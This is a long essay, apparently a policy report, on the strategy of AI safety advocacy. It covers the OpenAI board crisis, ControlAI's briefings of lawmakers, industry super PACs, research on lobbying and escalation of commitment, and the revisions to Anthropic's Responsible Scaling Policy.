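In 2017, Carrick Flynn wanted advocates to make few policy recommendations until the situation was clearer. Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022, campaigning mainly on preventing pandemics. A super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn. Most of its money came from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Flynn finished a distant second in the Democratic primary.

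The commenter who had answered Bergal called this one of the riskiest things the community had ever done. It linked concern for the long-term future to one party and two of that party's largest donors. But the commenter saw almost no sign in the following months that the cause had become politicised, and suggested that funders should worry less.

That was a weak test, as the commenter partly acknowledged, because Flynn lost in the primary and Republicans never had to run against those ideas. Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed that November, which hurt the community more, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. By 2025, White House adviser David Sacks was blaming "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI. According to Fortune (2025), he meant funding largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people in AI safety. The community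 had become a political target after all, but there is little reason to blame Flynn's campaign.

The defeat suggested that a lot of outside money can't easily win a seat for a little-known candidate. Learning this cost the donors over $10 million, and they could have learned much of it from the records of earlier self-funded candidates.

### The OpenAI board: a safeguard used once

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public no examples. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it had a duty to put humanity ahead of investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and the company reinstated Altman. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

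It is debatable whether OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman to make AI safer. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not concerns about product safety. But AI safety strategists had put some hope in OpenAI's unusual structure, and the dismissal showed how weak it was. The directors could legally replace the chief executive, but the staff could leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

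Analysts might have foreseen this by asking what each group would do after a dismissal. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they stood to lose a lot of money. The directors could have prepared staff and investors, or published their reasons. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, did not publicly accuse Altman of withholding information from the board until May 2024, too late to affect the outcome.

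Of the three cases, the attempt to remove Altman most clearly made it harder to try again. OpenAI could still release another model in stages, and another candidate could still run for Congress. The OpenAI nonprofit kept its legal power to choose directors after the company reorganised in 2025, but the people who had been willing to use it against Altman were gone, and their successors had seen what happened to them.

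### When some of the warnings came true

Leicht's main example of crying wolf was AI-assisted pathogens. Hacking is a better test of the argument because much of the predicted harm occurred. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 177 reported cyberattacks involving AI in 2026 up to November 17, compared with 80 in 2025 and 27 in 2024. AI carried out at least part of the attack in 79 of the 2026 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and none of the 2024 cases. Some of the increase may come from journalists and security firms paying more attention. Only 57 of the database's 289 incidents were reported by two or more independent publishers.

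Forlini (2026) reported in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that a hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites in September. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, for about $50 per successful breach.

The Trump administration revived government testing in June, and members of both parties promoted AI safety bills in September, which suggests that earlier warnings had not used up advocates' credibility. People who reject talk of human extinction could still take hacking seriously. The security experts quoted in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) objected to "AI doomer" narratives but regarded the risks as real and largely controllable with established methods. More than 100 people, including leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI-enabled attacks could soon endanger hospitals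 and other organisations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

So the earlier warnings did not stop governments from responding once the harm was visible. But credibility matters most before then, when officials have little evidence beyond the warning itself. The administration did little to prepare for AI hacking in 2025. Nobody can tell how much of that was because officials had tired of warnings and how much was because the administration disliked regulation. The hacking also did not show that the warnings about pathogens were right, and the trial with laboratory novices gave officials who felt misled about pathogens little reason to change their minds.

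### The industry's campaign groups

In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with over $100 million to spend on candidates who favoured light regulation. Its founders presented it as a response to AI safety advocates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, quotes them describing a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and calling the network "the counterforce".

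Some of the network's backers had also fought SB 1047. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz masterminded the campaign against the bill and that Ron Conway took part. This fits Leicht's prediction that the opponents would already know each other next time.

But the founders had a reason to describe their spending as self-defence. They copied the method from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $135 million with its affiliates in 2024 and won almost every race they entered. Josh Vlasto, one of the leaders of the new network, had been Fairshake's spokesman. AI companies also wanted things that had little to do with safety. The Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025) mentions data centres and the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Meta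 launched a separate super PAC in California, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*.

The timing suggests that the new network was a response to a success by advocates as much as a failure. In July 2025, the Senate dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws after both parties objected. A group that supports AI regulation had helped coordinate the opposition. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called the network a sign of desperation after that defeat. If he was right, advocates provoked the network by winning, and choosing their battles more carefully would not have helped much. Early advocacy probably gave the network a target and some of its urgency, but the industry already had the money and a method that worked.

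The network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. So the industry may have punished one lawmaker without electing an opponent of regulation.

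After that, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's biggest bet on such a race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races backed losers. Public anger over data centres was probably one reason. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits that anger with helping Democrats win.

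Opponents of regulation stayed organised, as Leicht had feared, but swayed voters less than expected given their budget. They may still have influenced lawmakers. In 2025, a spokesperson for a group that supports AI regulation pointed out that knowing the money is there is enough to make lawmakers worry about speaking up. Election results wouldn't show that a legislator had quietly dropped a bill for that reason.

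### What makes a failure cheap

A small first attempt leaves more options for later. When OpenAI released the third of GPT-2's four versions, it said that evidence of misuse could still change its plan for the largest. It could have withheld that version, although it could not have recalled the copies of smaller versions that people had downloaded. The board that dismissed Altman had no smaller step in place and no fallback plan when the staff rebelled.

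Advocates can also decide in advance how an effort will end. Bergal set a higher bar for funding organisations than for other projects, because organisations tend to continue even after a funder has decided they aren't worth supporting. A six-month project with one legislator ends unless somebody renews it. So does a law with an expiry date, although its supporters may then have to get it passed twice.

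Support from both parties makes it harder for opponents to turn a failure into a partisan symbol. Green-Lowe advised advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorsed, and to hire staff from both who would notice language that put one side off. Insisting on support from both parties takes time, and the compromises may weaken the bill. It would also have ruled out Biden's executive order.

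Low visibility helps too, since a private meeting that goes badly gives opponents little to quote. Habryka, another manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, reported that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to write publicly about their grants, because publicity usually harms such work. But if nobody hears about a failure, another group could spend a year making the same mistake. Advocates could reduce this problem by privately sharing a frank account with other groups, or by publishing one after the bill has failed and the officials involved have moved on.

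## What practitioners learn that papers do not record

Even a frank account of a failed campaign leaves out some of what the campaigners learned. They may have become good at telling polite refusals from real interest without being able to explain how. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. If much of what matters in AI policy is tacit, someone could read every paper on the subject and still not learn it.

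### Knowing how and knowing where

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard example in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). People can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance, and some are completely wrong about how they do it. A teacher can give instructions, but the learner still has to discover how to combine them. Polanyi thought judgement works the same way. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students can't use the lists until they have practised at the bedside.

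The political scientist James Scott was more interested in local practical knowledge. He used the Greek word *metis* (often translated as "cunning") for the skill of handling situations that are similar but never identical. A ship's captain can navigate the open sea anywhere, but usually hands over to a local pilot near a major port. The pilot knows that harbour's currents, sandbars and traffic, and much of this knowledge would be useless in another harbour. Scott thought politics required a lot of metis because politicians, unlike sailors adjusting to the wind, face opponents who are trying to outwit them.

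People who work on policy gain at least three things from practice. They develop skills, such as how to explain AI risk to a busy politician. They learn local facts, such as which adviser really decides a minister's position and what that adviser fears. They also build relationships, which determine whether the adviser returns a call. Strictly speaking, a relationship isn't knowledge, because it depends on what the other person thinks of you, so a colleague could learn everything you know about the adviser and still get no reply.

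### What ControlAI learned from its briefings

The campaign group ControlAI has published an unusually detailed account of learning by practice. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British politicians from several parties. Roughly a third were MPs, a third were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

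García Martínez (2025) reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that at least 80% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mostly help constituents, so hardly anyone in their offices has time to research AI. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

García Martínez started by looking for politicians who were already interested in AI, which was slow. Writing to politicians without an introduction worked better than expected. Repeated reminders annoyed nobody, and some politicians were grateful for them.

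The most useful advice about the meetings themselves is to open them as García Martínez does, by handing over the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and its list of signatories, which includes the heads of the leading AI companies. If an unknown advocate instead announces that AI could cause human extinction, the politician will ask how, and the advocate then has to prove it. When politicians read the names, they begin to wonder why these people are worried. Some object that the executives are just advertising their products. García Martínez answers that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some company employees risked losing millions of dollars to speak out.

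Politicians' objections sometimes rest on assumptions they don't mention until someone asks. One politician thought a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous system, saying, "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly. Comparisons with bridges or medicines can help explain safety standards, but the conversation may drift away from AI.

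Politicians are usually too polite to say a meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez pays more attention to what they do afterwards, such as supporting the campaign, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event.

García Martínez recommends keeping about 80% of the pitch the same and using the rest to try new arguments. Staff are a good audience for these because they ask more questions than politicians and are franker about what they don't understand. This advice fits Green-Lowe's view that advocates improve by making the same pitch many times. It also resembles lean experimentation, but without written predictions it is harder to know which change had an effect.

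New lessons seem to come more slowly after a while. After doubling the number of meetings, García Martínez wrote a sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which reports learning less than twice as much and says the first article contains the core insights. If that is typical, a new advocate could learn many of the basics in a few dozen meetings.

### Results without a comparison group

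One in three of the politicians in the first set of briefings publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, acknowledging the concern that AI could cause human extinction and calling for rules on the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the start that lawmakers would never support such a strong statement. The politicians' support is enough to disprove that prediction, even without a comparison group.

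ControlAI has since claimed much more, saying it has "proven" that its approach works. Andrea (2026), writing for the group on LessWrong, reported that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed later supported the campaign. By January 2026, with fewer than 15 staff, the group had persuaded more than 110 lawmakers to support it, and its work had led to two debates in the House of Lords.

This is an advocate's own account, in a post that also invites donations, and it has no comparison group. The lawmakers who agreed to a briefing may have been unusually open to the message. Britain's Parliament and devolved legislatures have roughly 1,700 members, so the 110 supporters are about 6% of them. Some of those supporters might have spoken up about AI anyway as it became more prominent in the news.

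The rise from a third to a half is also hard to interpret. The later figure appears to include the early meetings, so either more than half of the later meetings succeeded or some early listeners changed their minds afterwards. ControlAI's staff may have become more persuasive, but it may also be easier to sign a statement that a hundred colleagues have already signed.

ControlAI reports similar figures for the United States, where since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff and helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. These numbers measure the group's effort, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Members of Congress were also hearing warnings from others. At a hearing described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these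 committee members".

ControlAI could get better evidence in Britain, which has enough lawmakers for a randomised test. It could randomly divide 1,700 of them into two groups and invite one group to briefings six months before the other. If 2% of the later group mentioned the dangers of superintelligence in a debate during those six months, the test could reliably detect an increase to 5% in the group invited first. The result would be a little less clear because lawmakers talk to each other.

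### What lobbyists' clients pay for

Researchers have better evidence on the value of relationships in ordinary lobbying. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) studied lobbyists who had previously worked for members of the US Congress. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist who used to work for that senator loses a powerful contact but stays just as skilled. The paper compared these lobbyists with others whose former bosses stayed in Congress, using lobbying firms' reports for 1998 to 2008.

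When their senator left, the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. These figures include the full value of contracts that lobbyists shared with colleagues, so not all of the loss was personal income. The fall was immediate, with no sign of a decline beforehand, and revenue was still 20% lower three years later. The average fall was 36% for lobbyists whose senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for those with a contact on the Appropriations Committee. Lobbyists whose senator had sat on neither committee had no detectable loss.

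These results suggest that clients were paying for much more than general skill. But they don't fully separate the value of relationships from the value of knowing local facts, because a lobbyist's knowledge of what a senator fears also loses its value when the senator leaves.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared contacts with expertise more directly by looking at what clients paid for lobbying. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaigns. Clients paid about 8% to 10% more when the team included someone connected to a politician who worked on the issue, but only 3% to 5% more when it included a specialist in the issue.

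Politicians still seemed to want expertise. About 26% of the specialist lobbyists connected to a typical politician belonged to the opposing party, compared with about 17% of the nonspecialists. This suggests that politicians were more willing to hear from the other side when they could learn something.

A higher price also doesn't show that contacts were more useful than expertise. Bertrand and colleagues argue that contacts were scarcer. If many lobbyists can explain a tax rule but only a few can get a meeting with the committee chair, clients will pay more for the meeting even if they need both.

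What is scarce may be different in AI policy. ControlAI got many of its meetings without contacts, partly because politicians had nobody else to explain AI risk to them. But ControlAI was asking many individual lawmakers for their support. A group that needs one powerful committee chair to schedule a vote may depend much more on contacts. Neither study shows that the clients got the laws they wanted.

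### How access can bend judgement

Muehlhauser advised would-be strategists to work in a government or a leading AI company first. But many policy people had told Habryka that it was hard to think clearly inside government. In a comment on *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Habryka also worried that trying to place allies in government harms the thinking of the wider community that supports them.

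These reports are second-hand, and Habryka had no comparison with people in other jobs. Employees of AI companies and researchers who depend on a single funder might have just as much trouble thinking clearly. Officials may simply have less time to think.

Still, the lobbying studies show one way access could distort judgement. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists tended to follow their contacts to new subjects. If a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, the connected lobbyists became more likely to work on defence. An AI safety group could similarly drift towards whatever its best contact was working on, even if another issue mattered more. It would also have a strong incentive not to annoy that contact with unwelcome advice.

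ControlAI kept its wording about extinction when people told it that lawmakers would object. García Martínez also urges advocates not to hide what they believe. But advocates who adjust their pitch to what resonates can gradually come to favour simple, memorable arguments over true ones. Questions from staff provide some protection, although few staff know enough about AI to spot a subtle mistake.

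### What newcomers can learn from others

Much of the skill of briefing politicians can be written down. In April, Torres (2026) published a one-page guide made with ControlAI and PauseAI resources. It contains a plan for a 30-minute meeting, memorable phrases and replies to common objections. A volunteer with this page could avoid some mistakes that García Martínez had to make first.

The guide also shows how writing knowledge down can obscure where it was learned. It says its dos and don'ts come from more than 140 "congressional" briefings, although at least the first 70 were with British politicians. Advice to avoid jargon probably works anywhere. But members of the US House of Representatives can employ up to 18 permanent staff, so an advocate in Washington is more likely than one in London to meet an aide who has had time to study AI.

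Other parts of the skill are harder to write down. García Martínez describes sensing when people's attention drifts and when an argument has got through to them, which takes time to learn. Most of ControlAI's briefings had two presenters, so a newcomer could learn by watching an experienced colleague and discussing the meeting afterwards. In early 2026, the number of lawmakers the group had briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100 within two months, with only one staff member in each country. Its method for getting meetings therefore seems fairly easy to copy, though the number of briefings doesn't measure how well they went.

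Local facts are often easy to write down but awkward to share. The most useful ones may come from private conversations rather than from sources anyone can look up, such as an MP's speeches. García Martínez once made a politician slightly uneasy by taking notes too frantically. A leaked database of officials' private fears could do a lot of damage, and parts of it would be out of date after the next election.

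An advocate can partly pass on a relationship by introducing a colleague, and ControlAI asks for introductions at the end of its meetings. An organisation can also hire someone who already has the right contacts. Either way, the new person still has to earn the official's trust, and the official may leave office soon afterwards.

### Better odds or a better policy

Most of this knowledge helps advocates get a policy adopted but doesn't help them judge whether the policy is good. In the earlier worked example, a policy with a 55% chance of being good was worth 10 units on average. If skilled advocates raise its chance of passing from 10% to 20%, the average value of the campaign rises from 1 unit to 2. But if the policy really has only a 45% chance of being good, the same skill doubles the expected harm.

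Scott points out that people with metis judge a technique by whether it works, without spending long on why. In Daniel Defoe's account of the London plague of 1665, people knew they were safer if they left the city or shut themselves indoors, even though they thought vapours caused the disease. They could learn this without a correct theory because they could see who died. ControlAI can count its supporters, but it has no similar way to see whether the worldwide ban on superintelligence it wants would make people safer or drive the work into secret laboratories.

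Experience can tell people more about whether a policy would help or harm when the harm would come from politics or poor administration. A former congressional aide might know that a committee chair would treat a reporting bill as an attack and block related bills for years. Someone who had worked at the agency collecting the reports might know that it couldn't keep them secure, so the law would give foreign spies a list of the most valuable AI projects to steal. Either problem could make a policy that looks good on paper do more harm than good.

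But experienced people often disagree about policy as well. After hundreds of hours of discussion, Habryka found that people had drastically different ideas of how policy works. Most were pessimistic about most kinds of policy work, though many had one particular kind they were optimistic about. If practice reliably showed which kinds do good, more of them should have favoured the same ones.

An analyst may therefore learn more by asking former officials what they have seen than by asking for their overall verdict. On the reporting duty, the analyst could ask who would open a worrying report, whom that person would call, and what happened the last time a company refused to answer.

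## How public positions and past commitments block learning

Experience only helps people who can still change their plans. Suppose a former official convinces an advocate that a reporting law would backfire. By then the advocate may have recommended the law to a hundred lawmakers, hired staff who believe in it and accepted donations to promote it. People in this position often defend the law, and sometimes commit even more resources to promoting it.

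### Why people stay with a failing plan

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it or defended it. The best-known experiment on it is by Barry Staw, who described it in a working paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1974), and published it in a journal in 1976. He asked 240 business students to play the finance chief of a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research. The other half read that a different manager had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept declining. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

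Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it $13.1 million on average, while those who had inherited the same bad choice gave it $8.9 million. A struggling division might need more money, but that reason applied equally to both groups, so the difference came from whether students had made the choice themselves.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one failed attempt and one with mixed results, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. A meta-analysis of the wider literature, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), did link escalation to personal responsibility for the first decision. The effect is probably real but less dependable than Staw's result suggests, and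 much of the evidence comes from people spending hypothetical money.

Having to answer to other people can hinder learning. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment in which people thought more flexibly and criticised their own arguments when they expected to justify their views to someone whose opinions they didn't know. When they knew the other person's opinions, they shifted their own views towards them. But people who already felt committed to a position spent most of their effort defending it.

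Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed many studies of accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical mainly when they learn about it before forming an opinion, don't know the audience's views, and believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and sound reasoning. A group campaigning for a ban on superintelligence is in nearly the opposite position. It stated its view long ago and knows the views of its donors, who are likely to judge it by how many lawmakers it wins over.

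The people an organisation attracts also make its position harder to change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He tells them to mention this to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. This is a clever way to spread good practices, but attracting recruits this way also fills a company with people who will object if it decides that a practice they joined for was a mistake.

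### Tests that close off other options

Gans, Stern and Wu (2019), in *Foundations of entrepreneurial strategy*, explain why founders often can't switch to another plan after a test, although lean experimentation assumes they can. Analysis leaves founders with several strategies that look equally good, and they need to try one to learn more. But a real trial takes some commitment that is hard or impossible to reverse, as Clough explains in a summary of the paper.

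The online grocer Webvan, for example, built a large business to replace supermarkets. When this failed, it could hardly ask them to become its partners. Trying to cooperate can also close off options. Smith School of Business' *Solving the Entrepreneurial Paradox* describes the inventor Robert Kearns, who hoped for a deal with Ford. Once Ford had access to his technology, it decided to make the product itself.

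AI safety groups face a similar choice between advising AI companies privately and campaigning against them, and a cautious mixture would not be a fair test of either. To find out whether private advice works, a group has to keep secrets and avoid embarrassing the companies. If it later starts a public campaign, journalists may ask why it kept quiet, and the companies will stop confiding in it.

Writing for IESE Business School, Gans and Stern advise founders to test two strategies before choosing one. In a whole field, different groups can go further and commit to different strategies at the same time. Funders can then compare the results if they haven't become too attached to one of the groups.

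### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how hard it can be to revise a public commitment. The voluntary policy is meant to prevent catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks. The first version set out "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards, and promised a pause if a model became too capable before the safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the revisions.

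| Version | Main changes | Reason Anthropic gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause | Does not apply |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a broader case that a model is far from a danger threshold; allowed six months between full tests instead of three | Fixed tests go out of date, and frequent testing left less time to improve the tests |
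| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the tests for each level one level ahead | Abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Such thefts would add little to the risks in question |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause; added public safety goals and regular risk reports | One company cannot keep the risk low alone, and the thresholds proved ambiguous |
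| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; noted that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Readers found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None stated |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat better |
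| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; required full risk reports to reach at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | The threshold was hard to define, and some details were too sensitive to share widely |

Version 3.4 was still the latest on December 2, according to Anthropic's page on the policy.

Some of the early changes look like ordinary learning. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found, among other lapses, that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It extended the deadline because it decided that the original one encouraged rushed work.

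Version 2.2 is harder to judge, because Anthropic dropped the requirement about insiders in the same month that it first used level 3 safeguards. Its reason may be sound, but it should expect suspicion for dropping the requirement just as it came into force. Anthropic also widened the exceptions to its policy. Version 1.0 let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 2.0 extended this to cases where a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

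### Learning or retreat

When Anthropic (2026) dropped its promise to pause, it said that, as it had hoped, the policy had pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most quick biology tests, which meant it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests weren't strong enough to show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time slower studies were finished.

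Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that the policy worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable. Later levels seemed to require protection against the most capable governments, and he thought Anthropic could not achieve this in time without pausing, possibly for years. He did not think a pause by one company would help, because competitors would continue.

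He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed the next thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but pressure like this makes a company's findings less informative. Suppose an outsider thinks a model is equally likely to be above or below a threshold, and the company always reports "below" when the model is below. If the company correctly reports 80% of models that are above the threshold, a report of "below" should raise the outsider's confidence that the model is below from 50% to 83%. If it correctly reports only 20% of them, the same report should raise that confidence to 56%.

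Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. The policy had always allowed revisions, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called it an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

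The log gives some support to both sides. Several revisions added thresholds or increased what Anthropic must publish, which a company in simple retreat would have little reason to do. But the biggest changes to what it must do about a dangerous model loosened the rules. If Anthropic had only been learning, it would probably have found more of its old rules too weak. The competition problem was also known beforehand, since the evaluation group METR, which developed the idea with Karnofsky, had warned in 2023 that cautious companies might slow down while others rushed ahead. They did learn from practice how ambiguous the thresholds were and how strongly people would object to changes.

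Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, so it took a year to replace rules that he thought were distorting the company's work every day.

Events in November 2026 gave some support to his argument that milder consequences would make honesty easier. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. Under the old policy, such an admission could have forced a pause. But the filing was a prospectus for investors, where companies have legal reasons to disclose risks.

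Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So it could still pause without a general promise to do so. But it paused only release, and Amodei continued to call a pause in development infeasible and undesirable.

### Changing the method but keeping the view

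The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, changed more drastically. It had spent most of its history on the theory of how to make very capable AI safe. In 2020 it reported that its main research programme since 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research, because it thought research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team, which worked on the underlying mathematics, left that year.

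MIRI had put years of work and much of its reputation into that research, so its decision to give the work a lower priority is good evidence that an organisation can resist escalation. But the failures fitted what its leaders already believed, that making such AI safe is extremely hard. Evidence against that belief would be a tougher test, and MIRI has since made the belief harder to give up. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they would have to contradict their own book's title if a new technique made superintelligence look much safer.

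Advocacy groups drop demands when they learn that politicians won't accept them. Encode co-sponsored California's SB 1047 and later, in response to evidence about what could pass, sponsored SB 53, which left out SB 1047's shutdown rule. A group that learned its demand would do harm would find it more awkward to say so, because it would have to tell its supporters that they had helped promote a bad idea.

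Charities that provide a service can get clearer evidence. Evidence Action lent money to poor families in Bangladesh so that a family member could travel for seasonal work. A large evaluation found that the expanded programme had not led more people to travel, and partly for that reason the charity closed the programme in 2019.

Analysts can become just as attached to their published views. When Karnofsky defended the new policy, commenters quoted his earlier essays in favour of if-then commitments against him. Muehlhauser held both his old and new views on subsidies only weakly, which made his reversal easier. Williams and Freund of GovAI began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. Their article reports both reactions, so readers can see what changed their minds.

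### Making it easier to change course

Staw's experiment suggests having someone else decide whether to continue a project. A funder could ask a grantmaker who had no part in the original decision to review each large grant. The reviewer would know less about the project but would have no earlier judgement to defend.

People can also say in advance what would change their minds. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. That promise would be much easier to check if the company named the findings that would end this belief. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows how this can work for a smaller question. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It set a deadline of January 2027, said how it would judge the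 result and expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It reported success in October 2026. Anthropic judged its own performance, but it had less room to redefine success because it had already said how it would judge the result.

If-then commitments go further by attaching an action to the finding. Anthropic's experience suggests that they work best when people can tell whether the condition has been met and can bear the consequences of responding. If the response would be ruinous, the people who judge the condition have a strong reason to say it hasn't been met.

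An expiry date makes supporters argue for continuing a policy, instead of leaving opponents to argue for ending it. It doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will reconsider the policy. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act, an American antiterrorism law, were due to expire, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date probably works better if the law also requires an independent evaluation shortly beforehand.

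Outside reviewers can judge whether a condition has been met without bearing the burden of responding. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must be free to publish criticism. Karnofsky says suitable organisations are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the work. Reviewers can also have their own views to defend. METR, for example, would know a great deal about the policy, but it helped invent policies of this kind.

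### Promises that are too easy to change

The main objection to this flexibility is that nobody will believe a commitment that its maker can easily revise. A company may accept a costly safeguard only if it trusts its competitors to do the same. Mowshowitz wrote that after version 3.0 there were "no commitments, only statements of intent". He thought that treating broken promises as serious had been very good for safety.

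Karnofsky replies that a revision that takes a year of effort is hardly easy, and that a bad promise can make it harder to do the right thing later. He also doubts that any leading company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. If so, the promise to pause gave outsiders false reassurance. But people may have joined Anthropic, or copied its policy, because they believed the promise. Nobody knows whether public goals would have had the same influence in 2023.

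Companies can avoid some of this conflict by prominently stating the conditions on their promises. Version 3.4 promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Such a promise is less likely to become unreasonable when competitors behave badly. But Karnofsky admits that Anthropic can rarely be sure how well other companies protect their models, so it may seldom know whether the promise applies.

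A company could also make its rules for changing the policy stricter than the policy itself. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It could instead let only stricter rules apply immediately. Before loosening a rule, it would give three months' notice, and it would keep the old rule for models already in training. Outsiders would then have time to object, and the company couldn't drop a safeguard just as it was about to become burdensome. A harmful rule would last a few months longer, but that is a small addition to the year Karnofsky's rewrite took.
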